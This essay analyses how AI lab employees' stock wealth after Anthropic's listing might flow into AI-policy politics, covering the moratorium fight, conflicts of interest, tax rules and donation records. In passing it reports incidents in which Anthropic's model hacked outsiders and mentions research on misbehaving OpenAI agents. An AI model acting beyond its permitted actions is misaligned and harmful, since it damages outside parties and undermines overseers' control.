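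Leicht says his opponents expect Democrats to be the ones who regulate technology. In the poll Labow describes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. A strategy that depends on one party therefore gives up many persuadable voters. Leicht accepts that waiting is a reasonable bet, but not that every large group should make it. Transformer noted in its discussion of the Great American AI Act that delay could be very harmful if AI needs regulating urgently.

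### The alliance that beat the moratorium

Supporters of a broad alliance can point to a large victory. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only the Republican Thom Tillis voting to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Months later, one member of the alliance still spoke of "Big Tech's stunning 99-1 defeat" in The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025).

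The moratorium's opponents had little in common. Most Republican governors signed a letter against it, and parents whose children had died after being harmed online appealed to lawmakers, PBS reported. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that grieving mothers and "family-first conservatives" belong to the same coalition. She believes each state law makes the next one easier to win, so even a modest law can be worth having.

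The moratorium came closer to surviving than the vote suggests. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, on the Sunday before the vote Blackburn made a deal with Ted Cruz, the senator behind the proposal, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal policy group, produced an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups got it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Steve Bannon and another conservative activist reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. Late that day she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz, seeing that he was losing, endorsed the amendment too.

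So nearly all senators were voting against something its own sponsor had given up. According to The Markup (2025), a handful of Republican rebels had been enough to defeat it because the Democrats were united. Nicole Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, opposed the moratorium but warned against reading too much into the vote. Alvarez attributed the result to bad drafting and the Senate's special rules for budget bills, and did not think that almost every senator opposed such a ban.

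Transformer gave Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI much of the credit for the moratorium's defeat, but called it a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that she thought would spare child safety laws. Transformer bet that a moratorium covering only laws about extreme risks would have passed. Leicht concedes that the alliance is very good at blocking things but doubts that it would fight for rules on frontier models, and Transformer's account supports that doubt.

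The vote is also weak evidence for concentrating money, because Public First did not yet exist. Many separate organizations and politicians defeated the moratorium, and some of them had access to senators who would never have listened to a safety group. Leicht wants something similar. But in 2025 they all had the same simple demand, and somebody had to find the flaw in the deal and tell the right offices about it within a day. A well-staffed group with good contacts is more likely to do that than a new one with four employees.

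### What it costs to have many groups

Leicht concedes that more groups would mean more fights among them and that good operatives are scarce. Each group would also need its own lawyers and pollsters. High salaries already take a significant part of what super PACs spend, as Transformer points out. Suppose a competent group costs $2 million a year to run (an invented figure). One group with $50 million would spend 4 percent of it on overhead, while ten groups sharing the same sum would spend 40 percent. To justify the extra overhead, the ten would have to reach many politicians whom the one could not. They could save money by sharing lawyers and pollsters, but then they would look less independent.

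Opponents can also try to make a separate deal with each group. Cruz tried this with Blackburn, offering exemptions for the laws that mattered most to her and nothing for the rest of the alliance. He might have succeeded if his staff had drafted the exemptions better. A company could likewise offer one safety group the outside audits it wants in exchange for silence about everything else. One dominant network can turn down such offers for the whole movement. But it can also turn down an offer that many of its donors would have accepted, which is close to Leicht's complaint about the Great American AI Act.

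Public First already covers both parties through its Republican and Democratic super PACs, without paying for two separate organizations. This meets part of Leicht's demand for a group in every camp. It may not satisfy the politicians he has in mind, because a Republican who checks who funds Defending Our Values, the Republican super PAC, will find that the same nonprofit funds the Democratic one.

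## The case against AI lab money in politics

Leicht and the people who prefer a few strong groups disagree about how to spend lab employees' money, but both assume that it should influence AI policy. Many people reject that assumption. Conservatives and friends of the industry think rich ideologues are buying rules that most Americans never asked for. Some people who want much stricter limits on AI doubt that anyone who owns shares in a lab will pay to stop it. Others object to anyone using a private fortune to decide what Congress works on.

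### Rich ideologues

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict AI rules or moratoriums. She traces much of the groups' money to a few donors connected to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

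The approaching stock listings strengthened this complaint. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicted that newly rich lab staff would give through a handful of funders, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and that these funders would quickly become very powerful. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to understand the future and to have the right to make others comply. By September 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, one of the security hawks Leicht mentions, had called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

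These critics are right that effective altruists differ from the American public. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70 percent leaned left, 69 percent were men, and the average age was 32. The claim that they created the public's fears is much harder to believe. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its attacks. Years of funded research and journalism may have contributed to these fears. But voters also worry about scams and lost jobs, while donors concerned with extinction mainly funded warnings about other risks.

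The critics also tend to apply the argument to only one side. Palantir sells AI software to the government. Nathan Leamer, who told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing doom, runs Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. These interests do not make the critics wrong, but anyone who objects to a rich minority buying AI policy should also object when Andreessen Horowitz does it.

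### What the critics' totals include

Critics' estimates of safety funding range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $100 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, produced one of the largest estimates, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes from the New York Post. The magazine Compact counted one year's grants. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave a looser figure in a report on advocates who pay online video makers.

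| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | "Hundreds of millions" over a decade | Nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously |
| Weiss-Blatt, earlier totals | About $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Work on existential risk from AI |
| Compact | $1.25 billion in 2025 | Grants by six funders aligned with effective altruism |
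| Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion spent, $37.8 billion pledged | A donor network around Coefficient Giving |
| Pirate Wires | Well over $100 billion | Lab shares pledged to philanthropy, if the listings go well |

Weiss-Blatt's numbers depend heavily on whether they include $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two earlier summaries had come to $500 million and $883 million, and Weiss-Blatt then pointed out that they omitted this money. Once added, it makes up about half of either total. The institute received it in 2021 as a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, and may have spent a quite different amount on AI. If the institute passes some of the gift to other groups on the map, a careless count will include the same dollars twice.

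Weiss-Blatt has also published a map with a total of $2.879 billion. Such a total is a poor measure of political influence unless it separates money spent from money promised, and lobbying from research. Fortune reported that her earlier total covered efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, so it counted grants for computer science experiments along with lobbyists' salaries.

The Bull Moose Project's figures have similar problems. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, which probably account for a good part of the $5.9 billion. Pledges depend on share prices and on donors keeping their word. The Bull Moose Project also counts $611 million in political giving, and its list of recipients begins with candidates, 99.8 percent of them Democrats. It would take more than 87,000 donations at the $7,000 maximum per candidate to reach that sum, so most of the money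 must have gone elsewhere. Moskovitz also gave large sums to Democrats for years before AI became a campaign issue.

Public First's $80 million is about 6 percent of what Compact counted for a single year. But election spending alone understates the movement's influence. The Inquirer describes a decade of grants that produced trained people for labs, think tanks and the federal government. Weiss-Blatt is right to look for influence there, though her totals can't measure it.

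### What a shareholder gains and loses

Critics who want stricter limits start with the donors' wealth. Connor Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. Two months earlier, in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked utilitarians at AI companies on related grounds, warning that they might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

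Lab employees can support some safety rules without losing anything. But a donor who holds lab shares has a conflict of interest, because rules that affect the lab's expected profits also change the value of those shares. Such a donor may overrate rules that raise profits and underrate rules that lower them.

A promise to give the shares away does not remove the conflict of interest. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If an employee with $10 million in stock makes the same pledge and the share price then halves, the employee loses $1 million that they would have kept, and the causes they support lose $4 million. Someone who cares deeply about those causes may have more reason to protect the share price than someone who only wants the money for themselves. In *Effective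 Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) makes a similar complaint about utilitarians in general, saying that they can often convince themselves that what benefits them is good for everyone.

The table sorts four policies by their likely effect on the value of a large lab's shares. It is reasoning, not measurement.

| Policy | Likely effect on shares | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules | Close to none | Large labs already publish much of what such laws require |
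| Licensing | Could go either way | It keeps out new rivals but lets officials delay or withdraw a product |
| A pause | Large loss | The price depends on expected growth |
| Preemption | Gain, if the federal rules are lighter | One set of rules would replace many |

Critics of "regulatory capture" usually have licensing in mind. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. A license that only rich companies can afford would protect them from those rivals. But the government could also refuse them a license, and Anthropic had already seen in June how quickly the government could take its best models off the market.

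Of the possible AI policies, a pause in development would probably hurt Anthropic's shareholders most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it would still owe if a pause stopped its growth. A pause that bound every lab would be less costly to shareholders than one Anthropic adopted alone, and Mowshowitz notes that the company will agree to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Profits might rise for a while, since labs could keep selling existing models while spending less on new ones, but investors are paying for much more than the profits from existing models.

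Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' financial interests. Its founders keep 50.1 percent of most shareholder votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These arrangements may help the company resist pressure from investors, but an employee's fortune still depends on the share price. Now that the shares trade publicly, economists can test the table by checking how their price moves when a pause or a preemption law becomes more likely.

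The conflict of interest can affect policy even if every donor acts in good faith. If most donors like transparency laws and find a pause extreme, groups that work on transparency will grow faster, hire better people and become the experts whom the next donor consults. The people who feel most strongly that the labs should stop may never become donors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. If more people do the same, more of the stock will belong to those who were comfortable staying.

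The conflict extends beyond employees to funders of safety work. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest older funders, also have much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety groups if lab valuations fell by 80 percent. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose next wave of money depends on the two listings, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Bass (2026) exaggerates in saying that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is on Anthropic's "payroll" because funders behind it hold Anthropic stock. A grant is not a wage, and a foundation can sell its shares. But an evaluator is in a weaker position if its funders lose money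 when it reports bad news.

Some evidence goes against the prediction that shareholders will protect their shares. Pirate Wires reported that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July asking the White House to slow their companies down. But signing required little sacrifice, and a slowdown hurts shareholders least when it applies to every company. Public First is a better example because it took $20 million from Anthropic and still fought preemption. A fuller test would compare the growth of groups that demand binding limits with the growth of groups that help labs write voluntary ones. If lab money reaches both kinds of group at similar rates over the next few years, Williams's charge will look much weaker.

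### Anthropic's quarrel with its old allies

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the "most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The company replied that it was still committed to its plan to make labs compete on safety.

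A more detailed exchange had taken place in October, after someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The bill would have preempted significant parts of state law, and Nathan Calvin of Encode listed it among nine complaints about the company. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. In a letter it later walked back, it had told Congress that incidents in which its model hacked outsiders were best understood as a configuration error.

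Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei admitted some mistakes but said that the company's costly choices for safety far outweighed them. He named its support for California's safety law, its filters against biological weapons, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its delay of a powerful model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks that other considerations compelled several of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic has also warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash", which counts against the idea that the company adopted those views to please investors.

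The quarrel matters for the donations because Anthropic's employees may not share its opinions. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI's staff had not followed their president in their political donations. Some of Anthropic's staff may likewise fund people who oppose Anthropic. But someone who agreed with Adler would be paying to restrain the company with money that depends on its success.

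### Who decides what Congress works on

The democratic objection is that rich donors have more influence than other citizens over which problems candidates address. Each citizen has one vote, but a rich donor can also pay for the policy staff, polls and draft bills that make one problem look urgent and another look minor before voters judge the candidates' answers. This objection would hold even if every donor were wise and owned no shares.

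According to AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group, people who accept that AI might end humanity have a reason to move money and attention away from harms that people already suffer. For them, the danger dwarfs every other problem, and governments must prevent it in advance because a superintelligent system could act too fast for anyone to respond. Faine Greenwood illustrates the point with drone regulators, who studied whether drones would hit airliners or fall on people's heads. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the money had instead gone to bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly the drones themselves (Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*).

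Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously have also made a similar complaint. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety work "excluded the public by design", because researchers, executives and officials made the decisions among themselves.

Leicht's plan is especially open to this objection because he wants donors to act early, by helping presidential hopefuls choose a policy and decide how to talk about it. Few voters will ever learn that a donor's favorite think tank wrote a candidate's position on AI a year before the primary, whereas they can see a television ad and look up who paid for it.

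Defenders of the money can answer that most Americans want more regulation and that industry donors are spending heavily against it, so safety donors help the majority get its way. This argument supports spending on regulation in general, but not on the questions that most divide the donors Leicht describes, such as whether labs should keep their best models inside the company. Most voters have no opinion on that, so the donors' preferences would shape policy instead.

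### "It's coming anyway"

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the best reply to the charge of bad motives. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though this might have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander's evidence also weakens Greenwood's comparison, since hardly any aviation engineers worry about dogs. But sincere people can still misjudge a policy that would halve their savings, and billionaires have more influence than nurses even when both are sincere.

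Leicht, who admits that he does not like "the moral aesthetics" either, replies that the money is coming anyway and will do less harm if it spreads. This mostly leaves the objection unanswered. His reply is good advice for someone founding a political group, who cannot stop other people from giving, but it does not justify the donor, who can decide whether to give. Lawmakers can also still change some of the rules.

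Spreading the money among groups with different politics also addresses only some of the objections. If twenty such groups have money, no single clique controls the agenda, which should reassure people who fear a vanguard. But if all twenty depend on shares in the same two companies, the conflict of interest is as large as before. More politicians would also hear from more donors, but people who cannot donate would be heard no more than they are now.

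Donors could address part of the criticism on their own. They could sell their shares before funding work on AI policy, disclose their gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors, and support some organizations that want to stop their employer. They could also fund efforts to reform campaign finance. *Citizens United*, which upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one, leaves room for laws that would require groups such as Public First Action to name their donors.

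## How much lab wealth could reach politics, and what employees have given so far

In July Leicht expected many people who care about AI safety to be very rich within "just a few months". Many at Anthropic now are, at least on paper. Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and its stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range it had advertised, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by November 23.

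At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including all the shares that stock options, stock awards and convertible notes could still create. The 13.4 billion existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion. Press reports use both measures, and Nolan probably mixed the two when she described a fall from $1.76 trillion to nearly $1 trillion within days.

### What founders and employees own

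In *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated from the public filing that each co-founder has about 240 million shares and that the seven together own roughly 10 percent of the company. At the listing price, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, for a total of about $140 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same shares at about $99 billion a month earlier, using the price that private investors had paid in the spring.

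Nobody has published how much the other 5,300 or so employees own in total. The best clue is the limit on first-day sales. Directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares that day, worth $26 billion at the listing price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The group must own a good deal more than that, because most of its shares were still under lock-up, which bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing.

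Some employees had money before the listing. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former staff to sell up to $6 billion of stock at a company valuation of about $350 billion (Gülen 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). Little of this kind of money seems to have reached campaigns, perhaps because employees reinvested it. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a LessWrong forum post, believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier sales to exercise more stock options, because they would then have far more to donate if the share price rose. The company's valuation roughly quadrupled between the February sale and the listing.

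OpenAI is further from going public. In mid-October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still described its listing as a future event. A private company does not have to publish what its founders and executives own, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for OpenAI until it files a prospectus, and for now Leicht's premise rests mainly on one company.

### When they can sell

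Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table combines MarketWatch's list of dates with the outer limits that Canelakes reports.

| Date | Shares released from lock-up |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by staff and other insiders except the founders |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
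| Just after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| By mid-May 2027 | The rest, for most holders |
| By November 18, 2027 | The last of the founders' shares |

The batches from December onward include shares that belong to investors and business partners, so they are a poor guide to how much employees can sell on each date. The Associated Press reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders have to wait longest, although some of their shares may be released around May, and the October filing listed all seven founders as possible sellers in the offering itself.

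Employees may also sell their shares gradually. In August, Anthropic was considering whether to make ordinary employees sell through preset trading plans, which fix the terms of each sale in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. If it did, the money would arrive over many months, less suddenly than the word "flood" suggests. But an employee who wanted to fund a political group this winter could probably still do so with shares from the first batch.

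### Money already promised to charity

Much of the wealth is meant for charities, which are not allowed to spend it on elections. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants over time. Once shares are in such a fund, the donor cannot take them back, and the fund cannot give them to a campaign or a super PAC either.

The largest and least binding pledge comes from Anthropic's seven founders, who have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which would be $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes notes that Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, so it is unclear whether advocacy nonprofits could be among them. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, according to Lichtenberg.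 They were worth about $400 million in late November.

Employees have a much stronger incentive to give to charity, because Anthropic matches their gifts with new shares. About half the staff take part. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. According to the LessWrong commenter, the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later one's, with many individual variations. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost.

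TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, valued at $95 a share, and that the company would add roughly $53 billion. These figures allow a rough estimate of what the participants have left. If every pledge is matched at one of the two rates, early employees must have pledged about $15 billion and later ones about $8 billion. Under the commenter's limits, the early group would then own at least $30 billion and the later group at least $32 billion, leaving $39 billion or more unpledged. This estimate would be too high if many people pledged more than the company matches, and it leaves out the half of the staff who pledged nothing.

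Two other large sums, easily confused with employees' money, come from Anthropic itself, and employees do not decide how to spend them. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. It has also given Public First Action $40 million this year, twice the amount it announced in February.

Charitable gifts aren't counted as political money, but they can still help a donor in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings program for children, the Associated Press reports. The administration will probably remember such a gift, and Leicht has named Bessent as one of the officials closely involved in AI policy.

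### What $10 million in stock becomes

Taxes give donors the same incentive as the match. Suppose an early Anthropic employee in California has held $10 million in stock for more than a year and acquired it for almost nothing. Under the 2026 tax rules, how much of that money reaches a recipient depends heavily on who the recipient is.

If the employee gives the shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, nobody pays tax on the gain and the recipient gets the full $10 million. The employee can also deduct the gift. A rule that took effect this year limits the benefit to 35 cents per dollar for people in the top bracket, so the deduction saves up to $3.5 million in federal tax. Using the whole deduction requires a large income, because a donor may deduct gifts of stock only up to 30 percent of income in any year and has five more years to use the remainder. Another new rule reduces the deduction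 by half a percent of income.

A 501(c)(4) would also receive the full $10 million. The employee gets no deduction but owes no tax on the gain, a point Transformer clarified in a correction to its article on hard money. The nonprofit can sell the shares and spend everything on lobbying or public education without paying tax. But if it spends money on campaigns, it owes 21 percent tax on the smaller of that spending and its investment income for the year, which includes the gain on donated shares. If all the money went to elections, about $8.3 million would remain after tax. In practice a 501(c)(4) would mix such spending with other work, because it isn't allowed to make elections its main activity.

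A super PAC receives the least. The law treats a gift of stock to a political committee as a sale, so the employee owes tax on the gain whether they donate the shares or sell them first. Federal taxes take 23.8 percent and California's top rate another 13.3 percent, which leaves about $6.3 million, compared with $7.6 million in a state without an income tax.

| Recipient | Amount that arrives | What the employee gives up, compared with selling and keeping the cash |
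|---|---|---|
| Charity, with the 3-for-1 match | $40 million | About $2.8 million |
| Charity, no match | $10 million | About $2.8 million |
| 501(c)(4), for lobbying and education | $10 million | $6.3 million |
| 501(c)(4), all for elections | About $8.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Super PAC | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |

An early employee can give about $14 to a charity for each dollar it costs them, but only $1 to a super PAC. A donor who still has shares that qualify for matching would have to think election spending remarkably effective to choose it over charity. The gap is smaller for employees whose stock awards were taxed as wages when they received the shares, because they have less untaxed gain.

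This matters for Leicht's plan because much of the work he wants to fund happens before anyone buys an ad. A charity can pay for research on AI risk and for draft policies that any candidate may pick up, but it cannot write a platform for one presidential hopeful. So the tax code and the match favor nonpartisan policy research over groups with strong political identities, which Leicht wants to see in every camp.

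Even so, a small share of the money would be a large sum in politics. If insiders sold all of the first 315 million shares at $83, paid California's taxes and gave 1 percent of the remainder to super PACs, the donations would total about $165 million, more than the $125 million Leading the Future said it had raised by the end of 2025.

Many lab employees can already afford to give the maximum to ten candidates from their salaries, so direct gifts to candidates hardly depend on the listing. The stock matters mainly for gifts to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, which have no legal limit.

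### What employees have given

The most detailed count of staff donations comes from Transformer, which analyzed campaign filings up to the end of March 2026.

| | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 302 | 162 |
| Total | More than $880,000 | More than $300,000 |
| Median gift | $3,500 | Not given |
| Median total per donor | $6,500 | Not given |
| Largest donor's total | More than $146,000 | Far less |

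The typical Anthropic gift was the legal maximum for one election. The average donor gave more than $12,500, about twice the median, because a few people gave to many campaigns. The three largest donors gave nearly a third of the Anthropic total. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research until May, gave more than $24,000 to candidates and supported both of Public First's party super PACs.

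The main recipients were Alex Bores, who received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress, who received more than $110,000. Bores had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Wiener had written California's, SB 53. People at other safety organizations, including Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours, also gave to them.

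These numbers are slightly uncertain. Campaigns have to name donors only once their gifts pass $200, and the employers listed for donors are sometimes out of date. Transformer found that one person listed under OpenAI, who had given $17,500, had moved to Anthropic in 2024. The count also covers only direct gifts to campaigns, so it omits gifts to super PACs and to any 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private. One omitted gift is the $50,000 that Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave to a super PAC supporting Bores. He was at first its only donor.

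Anthropic also announced a conventional company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. Employees fund it voluntarily, and each can legally give it up to $5,000 a year. It had raised $119,019 when Transformer reported on it in May and had not yet chosen any candidates, though people expected it to support both parties. An established PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, so AnthroPAC had enough to give about a dozen candidates the maximum for both a primary and a general election.

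Later gifts were larger. Pho and Waldron reported in August that OpenAI's top donors had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups that backed him. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Dario Amodei's gift in July. It was larger than the total Anthropic's employees had given directly to candidates by the end of March, but only about 0.25% of the roughly $400 million in Amodei's donor-advised funds.

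By October, newer groups were raising money as well. Hashim and Irwin found that Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by tech workers, had reported $1.65 million in new donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new safety PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Hashim and Irwin credit employees of both labs with part of this growth, but these totals don't show how much.

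It is too early to see whether the listing has changed employees' giving. The committee reports due on December 3 cover gifts only up to November 23, the stock's third day of trading. Year-end reports, due on January 31, will be the first to cover several weeks in which employees could sell shares.

Only a small minority of lab employees have given noticeable sums to politics so far, including the roughly 70 early donors at Anthropic. That could change quickly, since most of the staff's wealth was locked up when these people gave. But the same employees have promised about $23 billion to charity, and their direct gifts to candidates come to less than 0.01% of that.

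### Whether the donors disagree

Leicht calls the range of donors' views "astounding", and his case for many groups depends on that range, because a few groups could represent donors well enough if most of them wanted roughly the same thing. The donation records show little variety. Anthropic's employees gave a third of their money to two Democrats with similar records, and OpenAI's leading donors favored one of the same two, against the wishes of their company's president.

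One explanation is that the donors do agree. Many of them belong to the same community and get their political advice from the same places, so they tend to give to the same candidates. Transformer found public LessWrong threads in which people urged readers to support particular candidates, including Bores and Wiener, and many of OpenAI's largest donors appeared to work on safety.

But the donors might also have written the same checks while disagreeing about nearly everything. Bores and Wiener were unusual in having passed AI safety laws, which mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risks. Both people who want to nationalize the labs and people who want the government to trust them as responsible stewards can support such laws, and neither group had a candidate who offered exactly what it wanted. A gift to Bores shows that the donor preferred him to his opponents in one primary,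 but it shows very little about what the donor would ask of Congress.

It is even harder to infer the views of employees who gave nothing. Leicht predicts that potential donors who dislike the current safety coalition will hold back, so on his account the donation records would leave out the people who disagree with it most. The low number of donors fits his theory, but it would also fit if most employees had no interest in politics or were waiting to sell their stock.

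There is clear evidence of disagreement at the top of OpenAI. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, about twenty times what the staff of both labs together had given directly to candidates by the end of March. Most of the known political money from people inside the labs therefore went to the opponents of the candidates their colleagues liked. This split is wider than any between two safety groups, but it is not the kind Leicht has in mind, since he is writing about donors who want the government to take AI risk more seriously.

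The mix of potential donors is also changing. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, but the company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and former employees told her that it has struggled to keep its original culture. Early employees probably have the largest stakes, but they can also have donations matched on twice as large a fraction of their equity as later employees, at three times the rate. If they use the match, much of their wealth will go to charity. In the rough estimate above, later employees have at least $24 billion in unpledged stock, compared with $15 billion for early employees. The money available for politics may therefore belong largely to people who joined for reasons other than AI safety, and nobody has surveyed their views on AI policy.

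Future filings will help a little in judging Leicht's description. It will look more accurate if lab employees start giving to Republicans who favor safety rules, or to groups that accept preemption in exchange for a federal law, and exaggerated if they keep choosing the same few Democrats when they have other options. A quicker test would be to collect a few dozen of the five-item lists he asks donors to write and see how much they differ.

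## What campaign money buys, and what AI money bought in 2026

Leicht doubts that lab employees could win many elections even if they gave on this scale. He writes in *The Flood* that money spent on hard-fought races "is never going to be all that helpful". He is more hopeful about getting politicians to care about AI safety. Research on how far campaigns move voters can test his doubt about elections, but his hope about politicians depends on what they do for donors, which is harder to study.

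### How far campaigns move voters

Political scientists can measure persuasion by experiment. A campaign mails or visits a random group of voters and leaves the others alone, and researchers then survey both groups to see whether the contact changed how people voted. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect in general elections was zero in both sets.

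Campaigns did persuade some voters in special circumstances. When they reached voters long before election day, they often moved them toward their candidate, but the effect faded before the vote. They also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who would object to them. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on a party label.

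Few of those experiments tested television ads, which take up a large part of many super PACs' budgets. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied them using records of ads and votes from 2000 to 2018, for offices from president down to state treasurer. They checked whether a party did better in the same county in elections when it had a bigger lead in ads. They also compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where people are much alike but see different ads. Ads won votes for every kind of office, mostly by changing minds rather than raising turnout. The effect was much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because viewers know less about the candidates.

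Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw measured how many more ads one party ran than the other. If both sides run the same number, their results predict no gain for either. This is one way two networks can spend millions on a race and cancel each other out.

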